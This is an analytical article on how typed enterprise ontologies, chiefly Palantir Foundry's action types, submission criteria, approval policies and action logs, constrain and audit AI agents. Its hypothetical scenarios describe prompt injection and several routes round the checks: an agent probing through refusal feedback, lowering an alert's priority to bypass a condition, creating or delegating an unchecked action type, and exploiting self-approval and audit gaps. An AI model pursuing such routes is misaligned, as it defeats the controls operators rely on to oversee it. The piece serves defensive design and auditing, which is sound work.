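# Typed enterprise ontologies as a control layer for AI agents

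## Ontologies, permissions and checks outside the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or moving money. A company that gives an agent access to its business systems needs a way to restrict what the agent does. It can write rules into the text that the model reads. It can also let the agent act only through an *ontology*, a schema that defines the things the company deals with, such as orders, customers or aircraft, and the changes that people and agents may make to them. With an ontology, software outside the model refuses any request that does not fit the schema or that breaks a condition attached to it. How far this layer limits an agent, and whether it leaves a record that an auditor can use, depends on what the software checks and what it cannot check.

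### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text or other output that a program must interpret. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. Another program reads the message, carries out the operation, such as a database update, and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

A common interface for this exchange is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The project's July release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. The specification's page on tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the sequence. A server provides access to a business system and, on request, returns a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists each parameter and its type, such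 as text, number or true/false. The client, the program that runs the model, passes this list to the model. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which executes the call and returns a result.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to validate all inputs and implement access controls. It recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and log tool usage for audit. MCP fixes the form of a request but leaves the policy to whoever writes the server or client, so two servers can both offer a refund tool while one enforces careful limits and the other issues any refund the model requests.

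### A rule in the prompt and a check in software

Suppose a company wants to require approval for refunds above $200. It can state this rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, or it can have the refund server reject unapproved refunds above that amount. The prompt makes the model less likely to request such a refund, but only the server check blocks the refund if the model requests it anyway.

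A model reads the company's rule in the same stream of text as everything else. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no separation between data and instructions. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing text in an email, a document or a web page. A tool returns that text to the model, which treats it as an instruction. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, after the *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. It advises reducing the risk and impact of these attacks, since a complete fix may never come.

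A model can also make a bad request without an attacker, for example by mixing up two order numbers or concluding that a sympathetic customer deserves an exception. With or without an attacker, the server receives a request for a certain amount, and its comparison gives the same result regardless of why the model made the request. An external check can therefore constrain a model that errs or has been deceived. A prompt rule fails in these cases because it takes effect only through the model's judgement, which has gone wrong.

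Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured part of this gap in *AgentPolicyForge*. The team at AWS AI Labs built a dataset of tool calls that comply with or violate policies from ten families, executed the calls and recorded the outcomes. They then tested agents that regulated themselves using a policy in the prompt against a setup that added a separately trained guard. The guard cut the rate of successful attacks by 40–44% relative to prompting alone, and it also rejected fewer legitimate requests. A relative cut of 40% would lower a rate of 20 in 100 to 12 in 100, so many attacks could still succeed. A trained guard can misjudge a request. Persuasive text cannot change the result of comparing two numbers in ordinary code, but such a check can only enforce rules that someone has managed to express in code.

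Even a simple comparison is a reliable check only if its figures are trustworthy. A server that checks a refund against the amount paid has to look that amount up in the payment records. If it accepts the figure from the model's message instead, an excessive refund can pass when the model also overstates the amount paid. The agent must also have no other way to move money, because an agent with the password to the payments database can bypass the refund server.

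### Two senses of "ontology"

Computer scientists borrowed the word "ontology" from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber, 2009) traces the standard technical meaning to a phrase from the early 1990s, an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". An ontology in this older sense names the classes of thing in a domain, their attributes and the relations between them, and sets constraints on consistent use. It mainly lets separately built databases and programs exchange data without confusion about what the terms mean. The constraints limit what a program can meaningfully state in the vocabulary, much as a database's integrity rules limit which rows it accepts, but they don't specify who may take an action such as cancelling an order.

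In enterprise software, an ontology can include actions as well as data. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?*, a page of the company's product documentation, describes a model of a business made up of data, logic, action and security. Objects such as orders and suppliers are the "nouns", and the actions that change them are the "verbs". Palantir says that every use of a tool depends on the caller's access to the underlying objects, and that a tool can have further conditions, called *submission criteria*, that software checks when the request arrives. Microsoft's Fabric IQ ontology similarly connects data, processes, rules and actions, according to chafia's *What's next for Fabric IQ Ontology*, a 2026 post on the company's community site about features then in preview.

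Calling a system "ontology-constrained" is not evidence that it enforces the constraints. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, describe a platform with more than 650 agents that uses its ontology mostly to prepare the model's input. The software turns definitions into prompt text and filters which tools the agent can find. In 1,800 test runs across five industries and three models, agents with this context were significantly better at using the right business metrics and keeping to their assigned role than agents without it. But the platform does not validate the model's output against the same definitions, and Tuan and Sanyal point out that an agent can get perfect context and still produce output that violates a constraint. Some sensitive operations do wait for human approval, which is an external check, but the ontology text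 in the prompt is closer to a well-organised instruction.

### The vocabulary of access control

Most of the terms for describing who may do what to which data long predate language models. Two of the most important are principles that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out for any protection mechanism.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the list of programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege.

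*Complete mediation* means that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. An agent that can bypass these checks with a database password violates the requirement. It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on a reliable way to identify the source of each request.

An *access control list* is attached to an object and lists the users or programs that may access it. The owner decides in advance who goes on the list. If nobody removes names, people accumulate privileges over the years.

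*Role-based access control* attaches privileges to roles, such as manager or analyst, and assigns people to those roles. This makes central administration much easier, but it works poorly for rules that depend on circumstances, because each new combination of circumstances tends to need a new role.

*Attribute-based access control* decides each request when it arrives by applying a policy to attributes of the requester, the object and the surroundings, such as job title, document classification or time of day. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards institute NIST, treats access control lists and roles as special cases that use identity or role as the only attribute. It also allows the requester to be a program, provided it acts on behalf of a person or organisation.

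A close ancestor of the enterprise ontology is the *protected subsystem*, which Saltzer and Schroeder described as a collection of programs and data in which only the subsystem's own programs can reach the data, and outsiders can only call specified entry points. One of their examples was a file that changes only if two users agree. The design that vendors now offer for agents is very nearly the same, with an order in place of the file and a list of permitted actions in place of the entry points. The difference is that the caller is now an AI agent, where it used to be a program with fixed behaviour or a person at a terminal.

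### A worked example: one refund

A support agent handles complaints for an online shop. It can call one action that moves money, `IssueRefund(order, amount)`, and the server enforces these conditions:

- the order is paid;
- the amount does not exceed what the customer paid;
- any amount above $200 has a manager's approval.

A customer writes in about order 4471, which cost $180 and arrived broken. The shop's records also hold order 4417, which is paid, cost $190 and has nothing wrong with it. The agent might send any of these requests:

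| Request | Type check | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `IssueRefund(4471, "a lot")` | Fails: the amount must be a number | Not reached | Refused |
| `IssueRefund(4471, 1800)` | Passes | Fail: the customer paid $180 | Refused |
| `IssueRefund(4471, 180)` | Passes | Pass | The right refund |
| `IssueRefund(4417, 180)` | Passes | Pass | A refund on the wrong order |

A request is valid in type if its arguments have the declared form. It is permitted if the conditions hold for this caller, order and amount. It serves its purpose if it does what the customer asked for and the shop intended, but the server has no information about that. The server has the payment records for orders 4471 and 4417, and both are eligible for a refund. The reason to refund 4471 and not 4417 is in the customer's message.

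The designer can write part of the purpose into the conditions. If the shop's software has verified the customer's identity, a further condition can require that the order belong to that customer. This blocks the refund if order 4417 belongs to someone else, but not if the same person placed both orders. Rules about the conversation are even harder to enforce. *Confirm the order number with the customer before refunding* is an ordinary instruction for a human clerk, but *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that an earlier system could not check such steps, because the code it generated to guard each tool call had no access to the chat history. A manager who approves each refund might catch the wrong order, but a $180 refund is below the threshold for approval, and if the threshold were lowered, staff would spend time reviewing more legitimate refunds.

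Tool-level permission is coarser than any of this. Since the July 2026 release, MCP requests sent over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a *gateway*, a program between client and server, can allow or block a call without reading the rest of the request. A gateway that checks only the name would treat all the requests in the table alike. Shang and colleagues built their dataset around this weakness. Every violation in it uses a tool that the agent is allowed to use, so a guard has to examine arguments, resources and context.

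Refusals also give the model information. MCP classes badly formed values and broken business rules as errors that clients should pass back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. An agent told that $1,800 exceeds the $180 paid will probably send 180 next, which is what the shop wants. An agent working towards an attacker's goal can use the same feedback to find a request that passes.

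The typed request makes a good record because a log entry with the action, order, amount, caller and time is far easier to search than a transcript. But the entry would show a $180 refund on order 4417, and nothing in it would look odd. An auditor would have to compare it with the customer's complaint to find the mistake.

### Measuring security and usefulness

Researchers who build such controls need to know how often attacks get past them and how much ordinary work they obstruct. Many use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools between them. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases.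 In every case, the attacker's text sits somewhere that outsiders could plausibly write, such as an incoming email. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the environment to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge as well.

*Attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes correctly. The benchmark reports utility with and without an attack, and under attack a task counts as a success only if there are also no harmful side effects. The two measures need to be read together, because a control that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero.

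In an early test of limiting permissions, Debenedetti and colleagues tried a *tool filter*, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data and loses access to the rest. The attack success rate on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, fell to 7.5%. The filter worked well when the user's task required only reading data but the attack required sending something. It could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The refund on order 4417 is such a case if a planted message caused it.

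The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the method. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models from six providers, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of task and attack. *StepGuard* (2026) reports the same pair of measures and adds a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks. Some third-party instructions in these tasks are helpful, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds in a document will fail at legitimate work.

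If the agent mistakenly refunds order 4417 with no attacker involved, the error counts as a failed task but does not affect the attack success rate. Customer-service benchmarks come closer to measuring that kind of error. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses τ²-bench, which gives an agent a written company policy and tasks at an airline, a shop or a telecoms firm. Some tasks require a refusal and others a correct change to the records, and the agent passes only if the database ends up in the right state.

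## Palantir's Ontology: how action types limit what an agent can change

Palantir sells data software to companies and governments. Its main platform, Foundry, contains a customer's ontology and the data pipelines, applications and agents that use it. An *object type* is the schema for one kind of thing, such as a flight, and each flight is an object with properties and links to other objects. People and agents change objects by applying actions. Palantir's *Action types* defines an action as a single transaction that changes the properties of one or more objects, and an *action type* as the definition that sets in advance what changes an action can make. For example, an action type for assigning employees could take an employee and a new role as inputs, update the employee's record, and notify the old and new managers. It could also be limited to human resources staff.

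Palantir's documentation describes how action types and agent access are designed to work, but it reports no attack success rates, error rates or other measurements of agents in use. Readers can learn from it which requests the software should refuse, but not how often an agent makes a harmful request that the software accepts.

### Assigning an aircraft to a flight

Palantir's *Submission criteria* gives the example of an airline with an action type for changing the aircraft linked to a flight. Only flight controllers may use it, and only with aircraft that are still in operation. Suppose an agent working for a flight controller concludes that a flight needs a different aircraft.

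The agent sends a request with two parameters, a flight and an aircraft, which both refer to objects already in the ontology. The builder of the action type has also decided which values the agent cannot supply. According to Palantir's *Rules*, a new property value can come from a parameter, from a property of an object the caller selected, from a fixed value in the action type, or from the current user or time. The caller cannot alter the fixed value, the user or the time. If the airline records who reassigned each flight, the builder can have the platform supply the name, so the agent has no field in which to enter a false one.

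The submission criteria come next. Each condition compares two values. For the airline, one condition requires the user to be in the flight controllers group, and another requires the aircraft's operating status to be "Yes". A logical operator joins them so that both must hold. The platform reads the status from the aircraft's own record when the request arrives, so a model's false claim that a grounded aircraft is in service doesn't affect the check. When a condition fails, the caller gets an error message that the builder wrote.

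The user must also be able to see what the action will change. According to Palantir's *Permissions*, this requires view access to the object types and link types involved and to the data sources behind them.

If these checks pass, the platform applies the action type's rules, which turn parameters into edits. When each flight has one aircraft but an aircraft serves many flights, the link is a property stored on the flight, and the rule overwrites it with the new aircraft's identifier. The rule determines which properties change, so an agent cannot change the departure time in the same request unless the builder has provided a parameter for it.

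Some action types run a *function*, a piece of custom code, instead of these declarative rules. A builder might need a function to update every object linked to the selected one, or to calculate a value from several records. Functions can do everything the declarative rules can, but they are harder to review. Anyone can read a simple rule and see that it changes the aircraft on one flight, whereas they have to read a function's code to see what it changes.

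An action can also have effects outside the ontology. Suppose the airline keeps crew assignments in a separate scheduling system, and the action sends that system a request through a *webhook*. Palantir's *Webhooks* describes two arrangements. A writeback webhook runs before the ontology changes, and if it fails, nothing else happens. But if the request succeeds and the ontology edit then fails, the scheduling system has the new aircraft and the ontology still has the old one. A side-effect webhook runs after the edit. The user may already have seen a success message by then, and Foundry does not show them a later failure. The "single transaction" therefore covers only the ontology. An agent that takes the success message to mean the crew has a new assignment could make further changes based on a false assumption.

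The conditions cannot verify that the agent chose the right aircraft. If two aircraft are in operation and one is needed elsewhere that evening, both pass the conditions, just as both orders qualified for a refund in the earlier example. The builder can narrow the choice by comparing numbers, matching text against a pattern or limiting the length of a list. Limiting a list's length would cap how many objects one request can affect. Conditions do not work on file attachments or on parameters that hold a set of objects.

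Each action type also has its own criteria. If a second action type lets flight controllers edit an aircraft's operating status, an agent can set a grounded aircraft's status to "Yes" and then assign the aircraft, and each request would meet the criteria for its action type. How well the operating-status condition limits the agent therefore depends on the rules about who can change that status.

### Edits only through actions

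Submission criteria protect flight records only if nobody can edit the records by another route. Each object type has a setting that controls this, and by default new object types accept edits only through actions. A builder can loosen the setting so that people and programs can also use forms, edit objects directly in a browsing tool called Object Explorer, or send changes through an API, the interface that other programs call. Complete mediation of changes to flights therefore depends on the flight object type's setting, and the airline also has to choose the correct setting for aircraft, crews and every other object type it wants to protect.

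The setting also affects how much access each person needs. Under the looser setting, anyone submitting an action needs edit permission on the *writeback dataset*, where Foundry keeps the current version of the objects, including users' edits. That permission also lets them view everything in the dataset. When users can make edits only through actions, they need just read access to the objects that the action edits. A flight controller, or an agent acting for one, can then reassign aircraft without general permission to edit flights. This stricter setting also lets users create objects that they cannot view.

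This is a good application of least privilege, but it makes read access more consequential. Anyone who can view flights can also change them through any action type whose criteria they satisfy, whereas in most systems letting an employee see the flight schedule poses no risk to it. A company that grants read access widely, for reports and dashboards, has to write its criteria assuming that all those readers and their agents may submit requests.

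Palantir's documentation makes the builder responsible for the permission settings on the object types that an action will edit, but the screen for configuring the action type does not display those settings. A builder could write careful criteria for reassigning aircraft without noticing that flights also accept direct edits. Tightening the setting later blocks new direct edits but does not remove those already made.

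The setting also does not cover the data pipelines that supply the objects. If an aircraft's status arrives every night from a maintenance database, someone who can change that pipeline can change the outcome of the operating-status condition without applying any action.

### Connecting an outside agent

Agents outside Foundry can reach the ontology through *Ontology MCP*, a server that uses the Model Context Protocol. In Palantir's *Sample architecture*, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Claude Cowork and Google's Gemini Enterprise all connect this way. Palantir's *Ontology MCP (OMCP)* explains that the builder chooses which object types, action types and query functions to make available. Each chosen action type becomes one tool, so the airline could give an agent the tool for reassigning aircraft and no other way to write to the ontology.

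Reading data is much less constrained than changing it. A single SQL tool lets the agent write its own queries over the exposed object types. An agent with this access can leak data through a permitted write. Suppose it can query passenger records and add a free-text note to a flight. A planted instruction in an email might lead it to copy passenger details into the note, where people with no access to the passenger records could read them. A webhook might also send the note outside the company. A text parameter accepts any text unless the builder adds a condition on its content. Palantir also warns that connecting a model hosted elsewhere makes the company's data available to an external client, so some disclosure happens before the agent takes any action.

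Ontology MCP also accepts prompt-level instructions. Palantir's *MCP tools and agent configuration* describes one text field for the server and another for each action, both used to guide the model. A builder can use the server field to tell the agent to look up an object's identifier before calling an action that needs it. The same page gives example instructions that tell Claude to search for an existing task before creating a new one, to prevent duplicates. If the model skips the search, the instructions won't prevent the duplicate. The builder would have to put that check into the action type, probably with a function. Anyone assessing a deployment therefore needs to find out which rules the action types enforce and which are only instructions, since a tool with strict submission criteria may also depend on advice that the model can ignore.

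A separate server, *Palantir MCP*, gives people who build ontologies more than 70 tools for work such as creating and modifying object types, link types and action types. It cannot write ontology data, so it could change the definition of a flight but not assign a different aircraft to a particular flight.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent connects with a token, a temporary credential that it sends with its requests. Palantir's *Application restrictions* defines the token's scope as the overlap between the permissions of the user or service account, the maximum the builder set for the application, and the operations the application requested. A flight controller may be able to open salary records, but an agent does not get that access if its application excludes them. Palantir's example is a control-room display that will never show sensitive content, whoever has logged in.

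Applications have these restrictions by default. A builder can remove them, which lets the application reach any resource that its user can reach. Palantir advises doing this only with trusted code. Until a developer migrates them, restricted applications created before June 1, 2025 can still call some undocumented internal services and perform some operations that nobody explicitly granted.

The flight-controller condition checks the identity behind the token, which may not be a person. According to Palantir's developer guide *Permissions*, builders can choose between the permissions of the logged-in user and those of a *service user*, an account that belongs to the application. With user permissions, the agent passes the check if the person it works for is a flight controller. If the application uses a service user, the airline would have to add that account to the flight controller group,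 and the agent would then pass every time, even when a baggage handler had typed the request.

*Agentic Workflows in Foundry*, a set of answers posted on Palantir's community site after a webinar, recommends user authentication, or an explicit design for acting on someone's behalf, when permissions and audit must be tied to individual people. It reserves service identities with narrow access for agents that run without a user present. For agents on a developer's own machine, it notes that the local software running the agent becomes part of the governance boundary. That software has the developer's access, and Foundry cannot control what else it connects to.

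Neither kind of identity shows who caused the request. If an agent with a flight controller's token follows a planted instruction, its request appears to come from the flight controller. This is the confused deputy problem again. The group condition does not prevent it, but the condition on the aircraft still applies.

A human confirmation step can catch some of these requests. According to Palantir's documentation for chatbots built inside Foundry, the builder can set each action to run automatically or only after the user confirms. A reply in the forum thread *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* explains the difference. In manual mode, the agent fills in the parameters, and the user can correct them before the action runs. In automatic mode, the agent applies the action based on its system prompt and what the user typed. A controller who sees the wrong aircraft in the form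 can change it, which no submission criterion could do. With Ontology MCP, whether the user is asked to confirm would normally depend on the program running the outside agent.

*Agentic Workflows in Foundry* also suggests that agents that write a lot of data return typed proposals instead of making changes directly. Ordinary code then determines whether and how to apply each proposal, and a person or an automatic check examines the result. The model has no write access under this design, but the code that applies its proposals still needs good rules.

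### Agents that can change the action types

So far the agent has worked within fixed action types. Palantir's division between its two servers helps keep them fixed. An agent with only Ontology MCP cannot remove the operating-status condition, and an agent with only Palantir MCP cannot assign an aircraft. But the servers don't prevent one agent from connecting to both.

Palantir supplies templates that do this. *Pro-code agents* covers agents that developers write with toolkits from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and publish inside Foundry. The template for these agents configures both Ontology MCP and Palantir MCP, and adds a software client that reads and writes ontology data directly. *Scoped permissions*, which describes the feature as a beta, says that Foundry issues the agent's credentials and confines it to the resources in its scope. How dangerous the combination is therefore depends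 on what the developer puts in that scope.

Suppose the scope is broad, and a planted message persuades the agent to put a grounded aircraft on a flight. The direct request fails the operating-status condition, but the agent could then propose a new action type that makes the same change without that condition. A reply in the forum thread *[Feature Request] MCP tool for creating/updating Action Types* announced that Palantir MCP could create actions that modify objects and links, though not yet actions that trigger functions. The new action type would also have to be added to the tools that Ontology MCP exposes, and developers can use Palantir MCP to manage that list for a pro-code agent. If the changes went live, the agent could assign the grounded aircraft with a request that passed every remaining check.

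Two agents could together reach the same result. Palantir's sample architecture includes an agent called AlertCreator, which creates alerts through Ontology MCP, and another called AlertResolver, which can update ontology types through Palantir MCP. An orchestration agent in the same diagram delegates work to other agents. Ontology MCP can also present an entire chatbot to an outside agent as a tool. In such a setup, an agent that has no permission to edit an action type might delegate the edit to one that does. An administrator who reviewed each agent's permissions separately could miss this, because each role would look sensible and limited.

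Review is the main obstacle to such a change. Foundry lets people work on a *branch*, a separate version of the ontology, without affecting the live version, called main. A *proposal* is a request to merge a branch into main. Palantir's *Data governance* requires every ontology modification made through Palantir MCP, including a deletion, to go through a proposal, which a human must approve before the merge.

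This requirement is weaker than it may sound, because the person who started the agent can also be the one who approves its changes. Palantir's *Global Branching application* lets people approve their own proposals if they have edit access. Under the default policy in Palantir's *Resource protection and project approval policies*, the contributor's own permissions usually satisfy the approval requirements automatically. A developer who asks an agent for a dozen changes and merges them after a quick look has followed the process, even if one removes a condition that another department relied on.

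A company that wants a second person to review changes has to set that up. A custom policy can name the eligible reviewers, require a minimum number of approvals and bar contributors from approving their own changes. The policy applies only to protected resources, and anyone with owner permissions on a resource can remove its protection. According to Palantir's *Branching the ontology*, a company must move older ontology resources to the newer project-based permission system before it can protect them.

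Once the approvals are in place, anyone who can view the proposal can merge it, even if they can't edit the resources it changes. Palantir's *Branch security* justifies this by saying that the merge only applies changes that others have already written and approved. That is reasonable if the approval was careful. According to Palantir's *Core concepts*, a single rejection from any user blocks the whole proposal until that user reviews it again and approves it. But the default policy doesn't require anyone other than the contributor to look at the change before it is merged.

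Someone reviewing the action type may also miss a change in what the action does. According to Palantir's *Explore other action types*, an action that runs a function stays on the function version the builder chose unless someone turns on automatic upgrades. With upgrades on, Palantir's *Getting started* warns, people who lack permission to edit the action can still change its behaviour by publishing a new compatible version of the function. An agent able to publish code could therefore alter what happens to a flight while the action type's name, parameters and submission criteria stayed the same.

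AI FDE, short for AI forward deployed engineer, is an agent that combines all of these powers and operates Foundry in response to ordinary conversation. Palantir's *Announcements* (2025) introduced it as a beta that November. According to Palantir's *AI FDE*, the agent can create and update object types, links and actions, write functions and modify data pipelines. By default, it works on branches and submits its changes as proposals.

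Palantir's *Security and governance* explains that AI FDE acts through the user's session, not an account of its own, and can do nothing that the user could not do. It asks for approval every time it executes an ontology action or publishes something. File edits and dataset builds need approval on protected branches but run automatically on others. Searches and other read-only operations also run automatically. Users can approve specific tools in advance for the length of a session.

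These are sensible defaults, but they all rely on one person. If a senior developer at the airline can edit the aircraft action type, approve the resulting proposal and apply the action, AI FDE can do the work for each step and the developer's attention is the only safeguard. Foundry's audit log attributes all the operations to the developer, as it would for manual work, so an investigator would probably need AI FDE's own session log to tell the agent's operations from the developer's.

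### The Clark–Wilson model

Most of this design has a precedent in a 1987 security model. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses worry chiefly about fraud and error in their records, while military computer security concentrated on keeping secrets. Their remedy, taken from bookkeeping, was to let protected data change only through *transformation procedures*, programs that someone has certified to take the data from one valid state to another. The system lists which procedures each user may run and on which data, and it refuses every other combination. The model also has a rule about people who can change the procedures.

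| Clark and Wilson's requirement | Counterpart in Palantir's ontology |
|---|---|
| Protected data changes only through certified procedures | Object types that accept edits only through actions |
| Users run only the procedures assigned to them, on the data assigned to them | Submission criteria and view permissions |
| A procedure converts untrusted input into valid data or rejects it | Typed parameters and conditions, with free text accepted unless a condition excludes it |
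| Every procedure records enough in an append-only log to reconstruct the operation | The action log, if the builder configures one |
| Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it | No general rule; depends on how the company assigns approval and action permissions |

To certify a procedure, someone has to establish that it leaves the data valid. Separate *integrity verification procedures* confirm that the data as a whole is in order, much as an auditor checks that the books balance. Foundry runs an action type as the builder configured it, so the builder and the reviewer have to judge whether the action keeps the airline's records consistent.

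The rule against running a procedure one has certified is meant to stop a person from approving a fraudulent procedure and then using it. A developer who approves AI FDE's change to an action type and then lets AI FDE apply the action has combined the two roles. A custom approval policy that excludes contributors removes the most obvious form of the problem. Clark and Wilson would also deny the reviewer any right to run the action. An airline could get close to this by keeping its ontology reviewers out of the flight controller group, provided they could not edit the group condition or add themselves to the group.

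The model also relied on authenticated users who could be held accountable for the procedures they ran. An agent weakens that accountability, because the user named on the request may never have seen the text that prompted the agent to make it.

### Microsoft's ontology

Microsoft documents a narrower set of controls for its Fabric IQ ontology, which is still in preview. Companies can grant permission to read, edit or reshare an ontology, according to chafia. *Fabric IQ Ontology MCP (preview)* describes a server through which agents can list entity types, Microsoft's equivalent of object types, and query the data in plain language. Microsoft says that when an agent built on its agent platform uses Fabric IQ, the requests run as the signed-in user and are limited by that user's permissions.

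These controls limit what an agent can read and who can alter the ontology. The MCP server is documented as a tool for discovery and querying, so it has no close counterpart to an action tool with submission criteria. Fabric IQ's rules can send an alert or start an automated action when stock falls below a threshold, whereas submission criteria can block a requested action.

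## Palantir's action log: what a typed record of agent actions shows

Palantir's *action log* saves each successful use of an action type as an object in the ontology. It is Palantir's counterpart to the record that Clark and Wilson required of every procedure. Palantir (2022) presented the log as a way to capture the decisions users make in Foundry, so that staff could later search and analyse them like any other data. An auditor investigating an agent also needs to know what the agent tried and failed to do, whether a person or an agent made the request, and why.

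### What one entry contains

Palantir's *Action log* gives the example of an action type called Close Alerts, which sets the status of selected alerts to "Closed". If someone closes ten alerts in one request, the platform creates one log object and links it to all ten. An auditor can start from any of the alerts, follow its link to the log object, and see which other alerts the same request closed.

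The platform supplies these values in every entry, and the builder cannot leave them out:

- an identifier for the submission and another for the action type;
- the version number of the action type, which rises whenever someone updates it;
- the time and the ID of the submitting user;
- the identifiers of the edited objects;
- any webhooks the action called, any notifications it sent and who received them;
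- whether anyone later reverted the action, with that person's ID and the time.

The version number is useful because the rules may have changed since the alerts were closed. An auditor who knows that version 7 closed them can ask what conditions version 7 had. But the version number may not reveal a change to a function that upgrades automatically.

Logging parameter values is optional, and an entry without them can be much less useful. For Close Alerts, the action type and the ten identifiers are enough to work out what happened. For the airline's action that assigns an aircraft to a flight, the edited object is the flight, and the entry stores only its identifier. Unless the builder also chose to log the parameters, an auditor could tell that someone changed the aircraft on that flight but not which aircraft they chose.

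Builders can also store properties of the objects a caller selected, such as an alert's priority, even when the action doesn't change them. This preserves some of the circumstances of the decision, but it works only for a parameter that holds a single object. If the ten alerts are passed as one list, the log entry doesn't include their priorities, and an auditor has to look them up on the alerts, where they may have changed since.

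### The same decision in a transcript

Suppose an agent closed the ten alerts after a technician asked it to clear the duplicates from a faulty pump. The transcript would contain the technician's request, the agent's searches and their results, the call to Close Alerts with ten identifiers, and the agent's reply that the duplicates were gone.

These parts are not equally reliable. The program that runs the agent stores the tool call and its result, so an auditor can trust them about as much as that program. The model wrote the reply, which could describe all ten alerts as duplicates even if two of them came from a different pump.

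| Audit question | Log entry | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Which alerts did this request close? | Yes | Yes, if it includes the tool call |
| Which account submitted the request? | Yes | Only if the program stores it |
| Which version of the action type ran? | Yes | Not normally |
| Which other requests closed alerts this month? | Yes, by searching the log | Only by searching every conversation |
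| What did the technician ask for? | No | Yes |
| What had the agent read before it acted? | No | Yes, if it includes the tool results |
| Were these the right alerts to close? | No | Often, by comparing the request with the search results |

An auditor who finds a wrongly closed alert therefore needs to get from the log entry to the transcript, which Foundry does not make easy. In the forum thread *How to trace ontology edits back to AIP Logic Function runs*, a developer could open a run of a model-based function and see every model call and the objects it edited, but found no way to get from an object with incorrect values to the run that had produced them.

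Matching the records by time can help, but one action can have two different times. The action log uses the time when the platform prepares to submit the edits. If the action type also writes the current time into a property, that property shows when the action started. The two times are five seconds apart in Palantir's example, and a busy agent could make several requests in that interval.

The record of prompts and model calls may also disappear before the action log entry does. Foundry's traces can include both, but Palantir's *AIP observability* gives seven days as the period for viewing past executions. For chatbots that can run commands in other Palantir applications, the retention window expires after 24 hours of inactivity, according to Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Chatbot Studio*. A company can keep more by exporting its logs and traces to a dataset, although Palantir's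 *Observability* warns that this may not be available to every customer. Without an export, someone who discovers a mistake two weeks later might find the complete log entry but not the prompt.

Palantir is working on a more durable record. *Agentic Workflows in Foundry* describes an emerging design that stores each agent run as a session containing its messages, tool calls and results.

### Edits that leave no entry

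A builder has to turn on the action log for each action type, and the log omits actions taken before then. If an action runs a function, the function's code must also declare what it edits. Once on, the log covers actions however they are submitted, so an agent's API request creates the same kind of entry as a click in the user interface. The log does not record edits made without an action type, such as direct writes to the underlying data source.

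A setting on each object type can make the first of these gaps less likely by requiring a log for every action type that edits those objects. A builder then can't add a new way to close alerts and forget to log it. Turning off editing for the object type removes the setting, so whoever turns editing back on has to restore it.

*Edit history* is a separate record attached to the objects. According to Palantir's *Enable user edit history*, it covers every direct user edit from the time a builder enables it. According to the forum post *How to display Edit History for an object in OSDK*, it also includes the old and new values, so it could supply the aircraft missing from the airline's log entry. Neither the action log nor the edit history covers changes that arrive through a data pipeline, such as the nightly update of aircraft status, so an investigator has to look for those in the pipeline's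 own records.

### Refused requests

The action log omits requests that fail. This matters more when agents use the tool, because an agent can send many variations of a failed request in a few minutes, whereas a person who gets an error usually corrects an obvious mistake or asks a colleague.

Suppose only senior engineers may close high-priority alerts, and an attacker's planted message tells an ordinary technician's agent to close one. The platform refuses. The agent then uses another action type to lower the alert's priority and closes it. The action log now has two entries, both for permitted changes. It doesn't record the refusal, which would suggest to an investigator that the agent lowered the priority to get around the condition.

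Foundry counts failures outside the action log. Palantir's *Action metrics* describes a 30-day display that works without the log and sorts failures by cause, with separate categories for invalid parameters and for users who do not pass the security conditions. Palantir's *Action monitoring* explains that a company can also set an alert for when the number of failures in a given period passes a threshold. An alert could reveal that a running agent keeps trying forbidden requests, but it would probably miss the single refusal in the pump example. The list of individual executions covers only seven days.

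In the forum thread *Log failure of Actions & FoO*, a team that wanted a longer record describes adding error-logging code to each of its functions, which was painful to write and hard to maintain. A function can only log errors while it is running, so this approach would probably miss a request that the submission criteria had already blocked.

The platform's audit logs are better for later investigation. According to Palantir's *Audit logs*, they cover activity across Foundry, including logins, new access tokens and data exports, and each entry's result field distinguishes success from failures such as a lack of authorization. They also record reads, so if an agent looked up passenger records and then copied them into a note on a flight, the action log could show the note, while the audit logs should also show that the agent's account had loaded the records. Palantir recommends sending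 the logs to the customer's own security monitoring system, where they can arrive within about 15 minutes.

### Telling the agent from the user
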